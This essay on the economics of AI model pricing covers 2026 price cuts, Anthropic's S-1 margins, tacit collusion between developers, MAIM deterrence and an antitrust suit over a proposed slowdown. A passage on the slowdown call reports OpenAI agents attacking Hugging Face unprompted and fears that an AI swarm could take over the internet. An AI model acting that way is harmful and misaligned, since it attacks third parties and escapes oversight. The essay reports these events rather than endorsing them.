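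In *Up the Stack*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Akash Kapur expect the scarcity to pass, pointing to earlier infrastructure booms that ended in a glut. Telecom companies increased their capacity 186,000-fold over seven years in the late 1990s, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, firms avoid this by building no more than they can sell at a profit. AI developers can't do that as easily, because they must guess demand a year or two ahead and because open-weight models run on other companies' computers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them serving open models.

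### Do customers treat the models as interchangeable?

Many customers pay extra for closed models, which suggests they don't see models as interchangeable. Using data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025) found that closed models kept about 80% of tokens at about six times the price.

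Benchmarks evidently don't measure everything buyers value. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took most of their customers from older versions of Sonnet and few from other developers, which suggests these buyers wanted Claude in particular. Buyers also needed different levels of ability. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. Most use was well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of ability, tokens went to models far weaker than the best available.

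Customers also seemed loyal. In any month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. But the firm-level data come from Azure, which did not yet sell Anthropic's models. A company that used GPT there and Claude elsewhere would have looked loyal to OpenAI. The share of firms using several models had doubled in two years, from about 25% to 50%.

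The study's estimates of elasticity are harder to interpret. To separate the effect of price from that of quality, the economists compared hosts that offered the same open model and changed their prices from day to day. A host that charged 10% less gained only slightly more than 10% in use, whereas Bertrand's theory predicts that it would win nearly every customer. If demand really responded so weakly, a host could make more money by charging many times its cost, yet competition among open-model hosts usually drives prices down. Customers probably respond much more over months than over days. The economists call the estimates preliminary and conclude only that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending much in the short run.

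In 2026, open-weight models rapidly gained share on an AI model gateway much like OpenRouter's, run by the web application host Vercel. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) put them at 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June, with less than 4% of spending. In July they had 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives 56% and 14% for August. By the October index they had passed 70% of tokens, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

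The August figures imply that an average token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much as one from an open model. The ratio is between five and six in Menlo's survey of US businesses, where open models had 19% of use and 4% of spending. The premium that Nagle and Yue measured in 2025 has thus persisted, even though open models have grown from a small part of Vercel's traffic to most of it.

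One likely reason is the growth of agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. By November they sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 19% a year earlier. A software company can give an agent's simple steps to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for the difficult steps. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average, the opposite of what Demirer and colleagues saw at Azure. Like OpenRouter's users, though, these customers may be unusually willing to switch.

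### How close the followers are

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that followers will keep the leaders' margins thin indefinitely. Training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but they say that matching it six months later is cheap. This is partly because of scaling laws, under which each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing that the previous step took. If the multiple is three, a developer that stops one step short of the frontier saves two-thirds of the cost. Better algorithms also make every level of ability cheaper to reach, and followers can learn from what leaders publish or, more controversially, train on the leaders' outputs.

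The cost of following the leaders is uncertain. Goldstein and Salib cite, among other sources, DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training its best-known model. That figure covers only the last stage of training and excludes earlier experiments and the base model, which cost millions of dollars.

In Amodei's example, a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion over a year after serving costs, for a profit of $2 billion. If sales are even through the year and the price drops to the cost of serving as soon as a follower catches up, a six-month lag cuts earnings to $1.5 billion and profit to $0.5 billion. With a four-month lag, the model only breaks even. The proportions are the same for a $10 billion model that would earn $30 billion. A leader can therefore stay profitable with a follower six months behind, but each month of lead is worth a quarter of the training cost.

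By the end of 2026, the lag was hard to express in months because the gap in scores could change so quickly. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's October index, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks later widened the gap to 19. A strong open release can shrink the gap just as fast.

Many buyers don't need the best model. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A company with a bill that size has good reason to find out which tasks a cheaper model can do.

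Narayanan and Kapur go further than Goldstein and Salib and describe a "commodity trap". In their view, the sale of model access meets the conditions of Bertrand's theory unusually well. The leading models perform alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of benchmarks. Developers have similar costs and can serve the whole world, and software tools make switching easy. For now, developers can still charge more when their model is ahead, though they have to keep reinvesting what they earn. Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to fall towards the cost of producing a token when progress slows.

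They support this with the record of railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines, whose builders mostly ended up bankrupt or with thin margins. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as profit. At a 5% margin, AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to earn back $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. Narayanan and Kapur note that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead thinks regulation, more than competition, kept railway, electricity and telecom profits low. If he is right, the precedents are weaker evidence about an industry with few rules on prices.

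The weak point in Narayanan and Kapur's argument is the claim that models are largely undifferentiated. Buyers pay six or eight times as much for closed models, which suggests they see a difference. The argument is stronger as a prediction about a time when progress has slowed and followers have had time to catch up. Even then, Narayanan and Kapur expect the leaders to try to escape thin margins by moving "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling coding tools and digital workers that customers find hard to replace.

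### The price cuts of 2026

Between June and November, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) lists the changes up to October. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, first for text the model reads and then for text it writes.

| Model line | Earlier price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna, a small model | 1 / 6 (June) | 0.10 / 0.50 (September) | 90% / 92% |
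| OpenAI Sol, below the flagship | 5 / 30 (June) | 2 / 10 (September) | 60% / 67% |
| Anthropic Opus, below the flagship | 5 / 25 (July) | 4 / 20 (September) | 20% / 20% |
| OpenAI Astra, the flagship | 10 / 50 (September) | 8 / 40 (November) | 20% / 20% |
| Anthropic Fable, the flagship | 10 / 50 (June) | 8 / 40 (November) | 20% / 20% |

OpenAI made its deepest cuts to the price of its smallest model, Luna, where open-weight models compete most directly. When it cut Luna's price by 80% in July, it published a chart of quality against cost per task. Woolf notes that at the old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on that chart. Since September, Luna's input price has been lower than that of DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash in April, though its output price is still higher. This is close to Bertrand competition. OpenAI cut the price of its flagships, which no follower matched,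 by only a fifth.

The leaders also competed with each other on price. On 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to sell shares, OpenAI released a new version of Terra, its model between Sol and Luna, at half the old price, according to *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026). OpenAI had its own reasons to cut prices further than Anthropic. Its growth had slowed early in the year, and *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the cuts as an attempt to revive growth, under pressure from Chinese open-weight models.

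List prices understate some of the reductions. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and developers charge a lower rate for text the model has already processed. Anthropic cut this rate for Fable by 75% in September and left its other prices alone. Woolf estimates that this made coding with Fable 70% to 75% cheaper, and that Opus 5.5 costs 40% to 60% less to use than Opus 5. He also found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. A leader's most expensive model therefore competes with the leader's own cheaper models as well as with those of rivals.

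None of this proves that margins are shrinking. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5. When serving costs halve, the price halves under both Cournot and Bertrand competition, and Cournot sellers keep the same percentage margin. On Vercel's gateway, the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April level while total spending rose. Telling the two kinds of competition apart requires knowing a developer's costs as well as its prices.

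### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before offering shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at such costs. An amendment a week later added the third quarter. The figures below combine Rijo's figures from the filings with computing costs from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026). The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtracting the other two quarters from the total.

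| 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

The computing costs here cover research as well as serving customers. Even if all the computing had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 52% of its revenue after computing costs in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Three equal Cournot sellers of identical models would keep 33%. If half the computing went to research, as in Amodei's example, Anthropic's gross margin in the third quarter would have been about 71%. These estimates leave out any other costs of serving customers, but they are hard to reconcile with Bertrand competition, and Anthropic was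 clearly charging for something that followers did not offer.

Gross margins overstate a developer's profitability, however, if Patel is right that it has to keep doing research to have any margin at all. Research is then a running cost like electricity, and operating margin is the better measure. Anthropic's operating margin was 8.4% in the second quarter and -3.3% in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on the $5.0 billion of short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the non-cash charges, the third-quarter margin would have been 8.5%, about the same as in the second. So in a good quarter the company can pay for research out of sales, but with little left over.

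The price cuts caused a small part of the loss. EconoTimes reports that new prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and that higher use made up for only part of it. With that $600 million, computing would have cost 56% of revenue instead of 58%. Most of the rise from 48% therefore had other causes, mainly that Anthropic needed more computing than it had ordered. In Amodei's model, demand above forecast raises profits because it leaves less computing for research. Anthropic seems to have rented extra capacity at high prices instead of cutting research as much as the model assumes.

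The quarter was also a partial test of Patel's claim that margins vanish when a developer loses the best model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, though Mowshowitz adds that summer may be a weak season. Weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth, but it does not seem to have lost customers on the scale Patel's two months would suggest. Rijo reports that in September its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But in a market growing this fast, a developer can lose market share to its rivals and still sell more every month.

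These accounts cover only Anthropic, which has the largest share of business spending. OpenAI, which cut its prices more, may burn through as much as $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, according to market reports that 吕 cites. The accounts also end too early to capture the autumn's prices. Opus 5.5 went on sale eight days before the end of the quarter, and the cheaper Fable came in November. If computing stays near half of Anthropic's revenue at the new prices, lower serving costs and heavier use will have offset the price cuts. If computing's share of revenue rises again after the expensive short-term contracts have run out, competition will have started to reduce the margin that funds the next model.

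## Can rival developers deter one another?

Anthropic kept about 8% of its revenue as operating profit in a good quarter of 2026, and a serious price war would wipe out that profit. A developer in that position would be safer if its rivals held back from cutting prices because they feared its response. Economists call such restraint tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that it need not involve any agreement or even communication. Whether the fear is strong enough to deter a firm from cutting prices depends on how much the firm would gain before its rivals respond and how much it would lose afterwards.

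### The threat of a price war

Suppose *n* developers sell identical models and have the same costs. As long as all of them charge a high price, they earn a total profit of π a year, or π/*n* each. A developer that charges slightly less than the others wins every customer and earns almost all of π that year. The next year the others cut their prices to cost and never raise them again, so the developer that cheated earns no further profit.

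The choice depends on δ, the weight a developer puts on next year's profit. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. A profit that recurs every year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) times one year's profit, so a developer keeps its price high if

(π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

If four developers equally share a total profit of $40 billion a year, each earns $10 billion. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, that income is worth $100 billion today. A developer that undercuts the others earns $40 billion once, so keeping its price up is more profitable. With a δ of 0.7, the same income is worth only about $33 billion, and each developer does better by cutting its price.

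Restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. The table's last column applies to a version with breakthroughs, explained below.

| Developers | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Highest yearly chance of a breakthrough, if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 11% |

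These requirements look easy to meet. A δ of 0.80 corresponds to an interest rate of 25%, and most large companies can borrow for far less. But meeting them shows only that restraint is possible. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the theory does little to predict whether an industry will settle on high prices, or on which ones. The threat also has to be credible, meaning that carrying it out must be in the other firms' own interest. A developer that is already losing money may not be able to afford a long price war.

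### When a breakthrough looks near

Now suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that one developer makes a breakthrough that puts it permanently out of the others' reach, perhaps because its AI systems have begun to speed up the making of their successors. The rivalry then ends, and with it the reward for restraint. Next year's shared profit counts only if the rivalry lasts until then, so the condition becomes

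δ(1 − *p*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this for two firms, but the same algebra works for more. With four developers and a δ of 0.9, restraint fails once *p* exceeds about 17%. In the example above, each developer's $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion if there is no chance of a breakthrough, $53 billion if the yearly chance is 10%, and $36 billion if it is 20%. The last figure is less than the $40 billion a developer could earn by cheating.

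The value of the breakthrough makes no difference in this model, because a developer is equally likely to make the breakthrough whether or not it has undercut the others. That assumption is doubtful for AI, where developers can spend extra revenue on more computing for research. Suppose the breakthrough is worth $1 trillion, and a year of extra revenue raises a developer's chance of making it first by five percentage points, at its rivals' expense. That increase is worth $45 billion today, more than the $40 billion in profit from undercutting. Restraint would then fail even with *p* at 10%. The threat of a price war is therefore weakest when a decisive lead seems close, which is when the other developers most need to hold the leader back.

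The 17% limit assumes that rivals need a year to respond. AI developers can change their prices much faster. If they respond within a month, four developers can keep prices high unless the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 24% in a single month. Data centres take much longer to build. If rivals need 18 months to match one, developers can no longer deter one another from building once the chance of a breakthrough over those 18 months exceeds about 12%. Developers can thus deter price cuts much more easily than big investments in computing, and they may not even learn of a rival's secret research.

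A firm also can't easily undo the capacity it has built, so rivals may have to accept a new plant once it exists. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a result by Kai-Uwe Kühn that firms cannot restrain one another's building at all if demand is constant and capacity never wears out. But demand for AI is growing and chips age quickly, so developers keep ordering more chips and have repeated chances to respond to one another. Growth also makes future profits larger compared with today's. If profits grow by 20% a year, four developers can tolerate a yearly breakthrough chance of 31% instead of 17%, as long as the growth doesn't attract new competitors.

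### Secret discounts and unequal models

The discussion so far has assumed that every developer can see what the others charge. In practice, AI developers publish list prices but negotiate discounts with large customers in private. A developer that loses a contract may not know whether a rival undercut it or the customer simply needed less. If it never retaliates, rivals can undercut it and blame weak demand. If it retaliates forever, one quarter of weak demand ends high prices permanently. Ivaldi and colleagues present a model from Jean Tirole, one of their co-authors, in which firms do best by starting a price war of limited length whenever sales collapse and then returning to high prices. In this model, weak demand sometimes sets off a price war even though nobody has cheated.

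Large customers make cheating more tempting. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government buys vaccines in bulk to break up collusion, because a bigger and rarer contract gives each bidder more to gain now from undercutting the others and delays retaliation. Sales of AI models are already somewhat like this, since a few heavy spenders account for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data.

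The developers also sell models of different quality. A developer with a better model gains more from each customer it takes and has less to fear from a price war, because it can still charge a premium after its rivals cut their prices to cost. If two developers have equal market shares and one has an advantage worth a quarter of its profit margin, the δ that developer needs rises from 0.50 to 0.67, as if a third equal competitor had joined. Giving the better developer a larger share of the market only partly offsets this.

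If models are better at different tasks, restraint could become easier or harder. Customers are harder to win by undercutting, which reduces the temptation to cut prices, but rivals also find it harder to punish a developer that cheats, because its customers are harder to take away. The cheap followers described earlier more clearly weaken restraint. If there is an even chance each year that an outsider sells the same product at cost, two firms again need a δ of 0.67, because high prices might not last even if neither firm undercuts the other.

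### Meeting in several markets

AI developers compete for consumers, software engineers and companies that build products on their models. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when competing in several markets helps firms keep prices high. A firm that cuts its price in one market may face retaliation in all of them, so a threat that is stronger than needed in one market can make up for a weak threat in another.

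*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates this with two firms that meet in two markets. In one market they can respond to cheating after one period, so restraint requires δ ≥ 0.5. In the other they need two periods, so restraint requires δ² ≥ 0.5, or a δ of at least 0.707. If cheating in either market leads to a price war in both, a firm that cheats might as well cheat in both. Restraint then depends only on the sum of the two conditions, δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 0.618. Firms with a δ of 0.65 would therefore cheat in the slow market if it stood alone, but not if they also risked their profits in the fast one.

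Linking two identical markets does nothing to deter cheating in this model, because it doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss that follows. But AI developers' markets are not identical. OpenAI is strongest among consumers and Anthropic among software engineers, so each could threaten its rival in the market where that rival earns the most.

Most studies of real industries have found that firms compete less intensely when they meet in several markets. Airlines are the most common example. According to *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, carriers with few routes in common did not cooperate on fares, while those that met on many routes coordinated almost perfectly. The effect was much smaller in a study of two Israeli food markets, hummus and instant coffee, where the same two firms lead. In *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, Eizenberg, Shilian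 and Blanga (2023) calculated that meeting in both markets could raise the firms' prices and profits by less than one percentage point. They thought the effect was small partly because the leaders could not discipline small competitors, and partly because the two firms did not each have a market in which they held a clear advantage. AI developers may each have such a market, but they also face many small competitors, namely the companies that host open-weight models.

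Uncertainty about demand can make linked threats backfire. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of an unexplained fall in sales that sets off a price war. If the firms treat the markets separately, the chance of price wars in both is 1 in 16. If a fall in either market starts a war in both, the chance rises to 7 in 16. Developers that can't see one another's discounts would have reason to keep their disputes separate.

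### How many firms can hold back?

A well-known theoretical model gives reason to think that restraint breaks down at around five firms. Selten (1973) presented it in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, subtitled "where 4 are few and 6 are many". Firms first decide whether to join cartel talks. Those that join can agree on binding limits to their output, and then every firm chooses how much to sell.

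A firm that stays out of a cartel benefits from the cartel's high price without limiting its own sales. In Selten's model, if all the other firms join and hold their total output to the monopoly level, the outsider earns a quarter of the largest profit the whole industry could make. If it joins instead, it gets an equal share of that profit. If the largest possible profit is $40 billion, a firm earns $10 billion by staying out, and by joining it earns $10 billion if there are four firms but only $8 billion if there are five. Selten calculated that a cartel would always form among two to four firms, about 22% of the time among five, and about 1% of the time or less among six or more.

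His model is of little use for understanding tacit collusion, however, because it assumes that firms can make binding agreements. Antitrust law forbids such cartels and may also limit safety pacts, such as the slowdown proposed in 2026.

Laboratory experiments in which people play firms suggest that restraint without a contract breaks down sooner. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms choosing quantities. They found some collusion between two firms. Three firms usually produced about as much as Cournot's theory predicts, while four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, reviewed such experiments and ran two more, with 368 participants. They found that collusion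 declined from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

The experiments don't reproduce the prospect of a breakthrough or the pressure of billions in investment. Still, their results for three firms fit Amodei's forecast fairly well. He expects the developers to earn Cournot profits while acting independently, which requires no deterrence. If they had to restrain one another to stay solvent, the experiments suggest that three to five developers would be too many.

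### What developers have done to one another

AI developers can lawfully hurt a rival by cutting prices, withholding access to their models, hiring its staff, suing it or rushing out a competing release. All of these happened in 2025 and 2026.

Price cuts come closest to the theory. OpenAI halved the price of its Terra model on the day Anthropic filed to sell shares, but both companies had been cutting prices since the summer, so any threat they posed to each other had not prevented price cuts. Their most expensive models, Astra and Fable, are a possible exception, since they had the same list price before and after the November cuts. Tacit collusion could produce this pattern, but so could competition between two similar products. Anthropic's September discount on coding with Fable is also hard to reconcile with an effort to keep prices up.

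Anthropic has twice withdrawn access to its models in disputes involving OpenAI. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through the next month, but reportedly because of a disagreement over Microsoft's rights to Windsurf's technology. That summer Anthropic also cut off OpenAI, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service. OpenAI called the decision disappointing, kept its own models available to Anthropic and released GPT-5 a few days later. Losing access to a rival's model does little damage to a company that has a comparable one, but it is a much more serious threat to a company like Windsurf, which depended on other companies' models.

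In mid-2025 Meta hired several researchers away from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI responded by reviewing its researchers' pay, and also hired engineers from Meta, xAI and Tesla. This made researchers more expensive, but there is no sign that fear of losing its own staff stopped either company from recruiting the other's.

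Hiring also led to a lawsuit in September 2025, when xAI accused OpenAI of recruiting its employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation. Such a suit may make companies more careful about what new employees bring with them, but it can't do much to stop the hiring. It also takes far longer to resolve than a new model stays ahead.

A quick competing release takes away the benefit of moving first instead of punishing the first mover afterwards. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. When OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other in September 2026, neither could have built its model in response to the other's that day, so both must have had one ready. A developer that expects its rivals to keep models in reserve has less to gain from launching early, but it also has a reason to keep one in reserve itself, so the result is faster releases rather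 than restraint.

None of these episodes clearly shows a developer giving up a plan for fear of what a rival would do, though successful deterrence is hard to observe because nobody has to carry out the threat. Google may have a different reason for restraint towards Anthropic, since it owns part of the company and would bear some of any losses it inflicted on it.

### Deterrence between states

Governments can make much more serious threats than price cuts. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, proposed a system of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything,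 and use it to gain military dominance. A threatened state would sabotage the project first, through covert interference, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, an attack on the data centres. States that expect this response have little to gain from trying.

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that a state would act when a rival's project became an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They want states to make this less dangerous by agreeing on which projects are unacceptable, responding in gradual steps and letting one another verify activity in their data centres.

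The plan requires a state to know how far its rivals have got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden jumps in ability could surprise states. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, with or without MAIM. They add that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that most developers' security is too weak to keep out a capable intelligence service. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because a state can see a data centre without knowing what its computers are being used for.

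States also need to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that states could draw an earlier line if necessary. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit.

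In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research, soon after it starts, could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. This is hard to reconcile with their answer to Abecassis, because a lead that grows faster gives rivals a stronger motive for sabotage but less time to carry it out.

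The most serious objections concern escalation. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues fear that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence. They also point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try to finish. In the pricing game, by contrast, a developer that cheats loses profits it would otherwise have kept. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that presses on would also have to pay for heavy protection and face increasingly severe responses. They think a state would be unlikely to take that risk, and that the threats would slow it down even if it did.

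*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But AI developers have good commercial reasons to secure their models against thieves, and much of that security would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

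Companies can't lawfully copy this system. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into another company's computers, deliberately damage them, or threaten to damage them in order to extort something of value. The act exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but that exemption doesn't cover a company worried about what a rival is building. Stealing a rival's research to gauge its progress would break trade secret law, and physically attacking its data centre would be criminal destruction of property.

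MAIM would therefore not give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a new way to restrain one another, but it could still affect the balance among them. If China threatened to sabotage the first American developer to automate its research, that developer might slow down, giving the other two more time to catch up.

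## When does shared restraint become an illegal agreement?

Developers that can't deter one another might agree to hold back instead, but in the United States such an agreement could be a crime. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and applies only where two or more parties agree. If Anthropic postpones a model and Google, no longer in a hurry, postpones its own, neither has broken section 1, but they may have if they promised each other to wait. Tacit collusion is therefore lawful under section 1, even when it costs customers as much as a cartel would.

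### Parallel conduct and agreement

Rivals rarely write their agreements down, so courts often have to infer them. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors had each refused to supply new films to a cinema in suburban Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Plaintiffs also need evidence of, for example, private talks or conduct that would have hurt each firm unless the others joined in. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they have had to describe such facts when they sue, usually before they can demand the companies' internal documents.

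Courts can also infer an agreement without proof of a contract or a meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas, and each letter named all eight recipients. Nobody showed that the distributors had discussed the proposal, but they largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

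Public statements can also be evidence of an agreement. In October 2008 the chief executive of the airline AirTran told investors that AirTran would rather let Delta, its larger rival in Atlanta, charge for a checked bag first. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within a week. When passengers sued, a judge found this suggestive enough to let the case proceed. In 2017 the court ruled for the airlines because the evidence was equally consistent with the airlines having decided independently.

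### The call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He worried that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

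Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. The plan would let developers keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

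Amodei acknowledged that the second step might conflict with antitrust law. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it would not have to join the developers' talks. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

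Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how these remarks became the core of a court case within days.

### Buist v. Anthropic

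On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and damages of three times what the subscribers lost.

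The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They say the companies made the agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, since Amodei likewise invited several rivals to join a plan that each knew the others had seen. But the film distributors carried out a specific request, while the public statements about AI set no speed limit, starting date or penalty. Altman's sentence is also narrow, because the work he didn't want to delay was giving people confidence that AI was safe, which a company can do without slowing down. And someone who asks the government for permission to coordinate may not have coordinated yet.

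Lehane's confirmation could be more damaging, because it establishes that the companies were talking in private. Talks about how to test models would be much easier to defend than talks about when to release them. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can try to find out which of these the companies discussed.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept improving that autumn, according to Artificial Analysis's scores. The plaintiffs can answer that the models would have improved more without an agreement, but nobody can observe how good they would have been. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

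The Noerr-Pennington doctrine allows companies to jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept this. They say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, only to their acting before they have one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They endorsed "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

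The accord covers the first step of Amodei's plan but not the second. Basu summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

A president's approval also does not protect the signatories from a lawsuit. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that federal officials' knowledge of a scheme did not excuse the oil companies behind it, because Congress had not authorized the scheme. The accord itself is probably safe, since companies that accept similar audits can still compete on price, quality and speed.

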